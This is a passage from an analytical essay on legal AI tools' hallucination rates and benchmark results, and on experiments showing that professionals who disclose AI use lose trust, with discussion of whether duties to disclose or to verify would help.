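| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI looks as good as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more places where a mistake could occur and took longer to check.

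The researchers included questions designed to be difficult, such as ones about recently changed law, so these figures do not measure how often lawyers met errors in daily work. But the tools also made many errors on ordinary bar exam preparation questions. The companies have since changed their products, so the table shows only how the tools performed in 2024.

The kinds of error may matter more than the error rates. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. In several answers it cited a real case but gave the opposite of what the court had decided. Sometimes it stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, apparently because the software suppresses citations to overruled cases. A lawyer would have no citation to check for one of the claims most likely to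 be false.

A reader can identify an invented case like Booth v. Allstate with a search that takes seconds, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools misciting real cases in this way. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, such a tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that does not support it.

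AI products outscored lawyers in the most recent comparison of the two, Vals AI's *VLAIR* benchmark, published in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers. Three legal AI products, ChatGPT and experienced lawyers working without generative AI answered the questions. Graders did not know who had written each answer. Accuracy counted for half the marks, the sources cited for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored between 78% and 81%, and the lawyers 71%. The lawyers' accuracy score comes from a vendor's press release on Business Wire.

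ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised products, which did better mainly on sources, by an average of six points. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question and had fewer answers that scored zero. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost marks for being brief. It also reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers scored higher, they led by an average of 9. These figures would produce an overall gap of at least 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gap of between 5 and 9.

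None of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested took part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors had to agree to the test and could withdraw before publication, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. The results also date from July 2025, and the models and products have changed since. Still, a lawyer who reads them could reasonably conclude that an AI answer is at least as likely to be right as a colleague's. That is a good reason to use the tools, but it also makes it more tempting to skip checking their answers.

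The number of false filings keeps rising. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 are from 2026. The total includes people who represent themselves, and it depends on how many people use AI and how many errors someone notices, so it is a poor measure of how error-prone the tools are. In one of the newest cases, from October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a specialised product, a Westlaw AI tool, without confirming them.

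Courts could use AI to look for such errors, but so far it raises many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were mistaken. All the models struggled with subtle errors. People without a subscription to a commercial legal database are also at a disadvantage, because neither they nor their software can look up every case.

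### What happens when people admit using AI

If Copeland had told K&L Gates where the outline came from, someone there might have checked it. But professionals have a reason not to disclose using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

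Trust fell even when the person said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Participants who knew AI well reacted the same way, although the drop was slightly smaller among participants who viewed technology positively. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, suggest that people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate to them. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed AI use that the person had not disclosed.

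Doctors face a similar penalty. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, while the others were identical but did not mention AI. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
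| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Reis and colleagues express the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary:

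$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{no mention}} - \bar{x}_{\text{AI}}}{s}$$

The effects are fairly small, with *d* ranging from 0.16 for competence when the doctor used AI for administration to 0.41 for willingness to see a doctor who used it for treatment. For trustworthiness when the doctor used AI for diagnosis, *d* is 0.30. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw no mention of AI would give a higher rating than one who saw that the doctor used it for diagnosis about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

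*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, confirmed the penalty with a different comparison. The researchers told 1,030 American adults either that a doctor used AI for diagnosis and therapy or that the doctor never did. Participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to follow their treatment plans and more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, sex and race made no clear difference to the penalty. It was larger among participants under 45, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Because a doctor who never uses AI may appeal to people who dislike it, the study cannot separate trust lost by using AI from trust gained by avoiding it.

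Both studies used advertisements for strangers, about whom participants knew almost nothing else. Patients with a doctor of their own may react differently. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), most patients said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said it would improve. They were predicting their reactions and could be wrong, but it is plausible that one line about software matters less to patients who have seen the same doctor for years.

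Disclosure does not always reduce trust in the work itself. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which readers trusted a text about equally whether or not its author had used AI, but thought authors who used AI were less qualified. In science, disclosure may increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with research abstracts. When an abstract carried no statement about AI, readers speculated about who or what had written it. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy, although readers gave the lowest ratings to abstracts written entirely by AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports mixed results from advertising too, and notes that the main experiments sampled only Americans, Britons and the Dutch.

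### Honesty against reputation

These results put an honest professional in a difficult position. Suppose that admitting AI use costs a person an amount of trust *d*, that exposure by someone else costs a larger amount *e*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. A person who cared only about reputation would keep quiet whenever

$$p \times e < d$$

Suppose admitting AI use reduced trust in someone by 16% and being exposed reduced it by 24% (the second number is invented). Staying silent would then lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above two thirds. That chance varies between users. Wilner discovered the AI use in Lacey because of its errors, so a lawyer who checks every citation is unlikely to be exposed. Careful users therefore lose the most by disclosing rather than staying silent, although they have the fewest errors to hide.

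Rules can change whether people choose to disclose their use of AI. California already makes police name the AI program on every page of a report written with AI, and Magesh and colleagues counted more than 25 federal judges who, by May 2024, had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann think a mandatory policy could work if organisations enforce it strictly, for example with AI detectors. They also suggest that disclosure would reduce trust less in workplaces where people see AI use as normal, but they do not know whether the loss of trust will fade over time.

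However, a fall in trust can be useful. K&L Gates's lawyers trusted Copeland's outline too much, and a disclosure that made them trust it less would have saved their client's request for documents. The professional who discloses loses some reputation, but the people who receive the work learn that they should check it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) provides some evidence that readers respond this way. In its experiment, news articles carried no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both kinds led readers to check sources more often.

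A duty to verify would address the problem in Lacey more directly than a duty to disclose. Federal rules already require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file, and the State Bar of California has proposed stating explicitly that they must confirm that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Lawyers can comply without embarrassment, since clients already expect them to check citations. But this works only where checking is possible. A doctor can confirm that a drug exists, but cannot look up whether an AI tool missed something suspicious on a scan.

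### Is opacity to blame?

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that companies' selective openness feeds public scepticism. They also ask how citizens could confirm that an AI-written legal ruling is correct when nobody can inspect the reasoning. They cite polls by Pew and Gallup as evidence of scepticism, but finding scepticism in a poll does not establish its cause, so these polls do not show that the public loses trust when experts use models they don't understand.

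None of the studies described here tests whether experts' poor understanding of a model lowers public trust, so that link is an inference. The disclosure experiments varied whether a professional used AI, and in some cases what for, but not how well the professional understood it. The results for doctors count slightly against the link. If people were mainly worried about opaque medical judgements, they should have minded AI much less when a doctor used it only for administration. Ratings for administrative use were a little higher on most measures, but the differences between the three AI groups were small enough to be due to chance, so participants seem to have reacted mostly to the mention of AI.

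There is better evidence that opacity troubles professionals themselves. *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare* (2025), a study of Lithuanian family doctors, reports that unclear reasoning lowers doctors' confidence in AI and makes them less willing to use it. Professionals may also overestimate how much the public minds. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026), a survey about using AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, found that medical staff worried more than non-medical staff about patients' confidence in their care.

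There is even less evidence about trust in institutions. These experiments and surveys covered individual doctors, professors, designers and firms. They did not test whether people trust the courts less after reading about false citations, or whether trust in science changed after *Nature* corrected the A-Lab paper. The Lacey order could plausibly raise or lower trust in the courts, because it shows both that invented law nearly entered a court order and that the special master caught it.

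Researchers could test the missing step with a small change to the doctor experiments. One group would read that a doctor uses AI and can explain how it reaches its recommendations. A second would read that the doctor uses the same AI but nobody can explain it. A third could read that nobody can explain the AI but the hospital checks its results against later diagnoses. If the third group trusted the doctor as much as the first did, the public's view of opaque models would be close to the reliabilists'.
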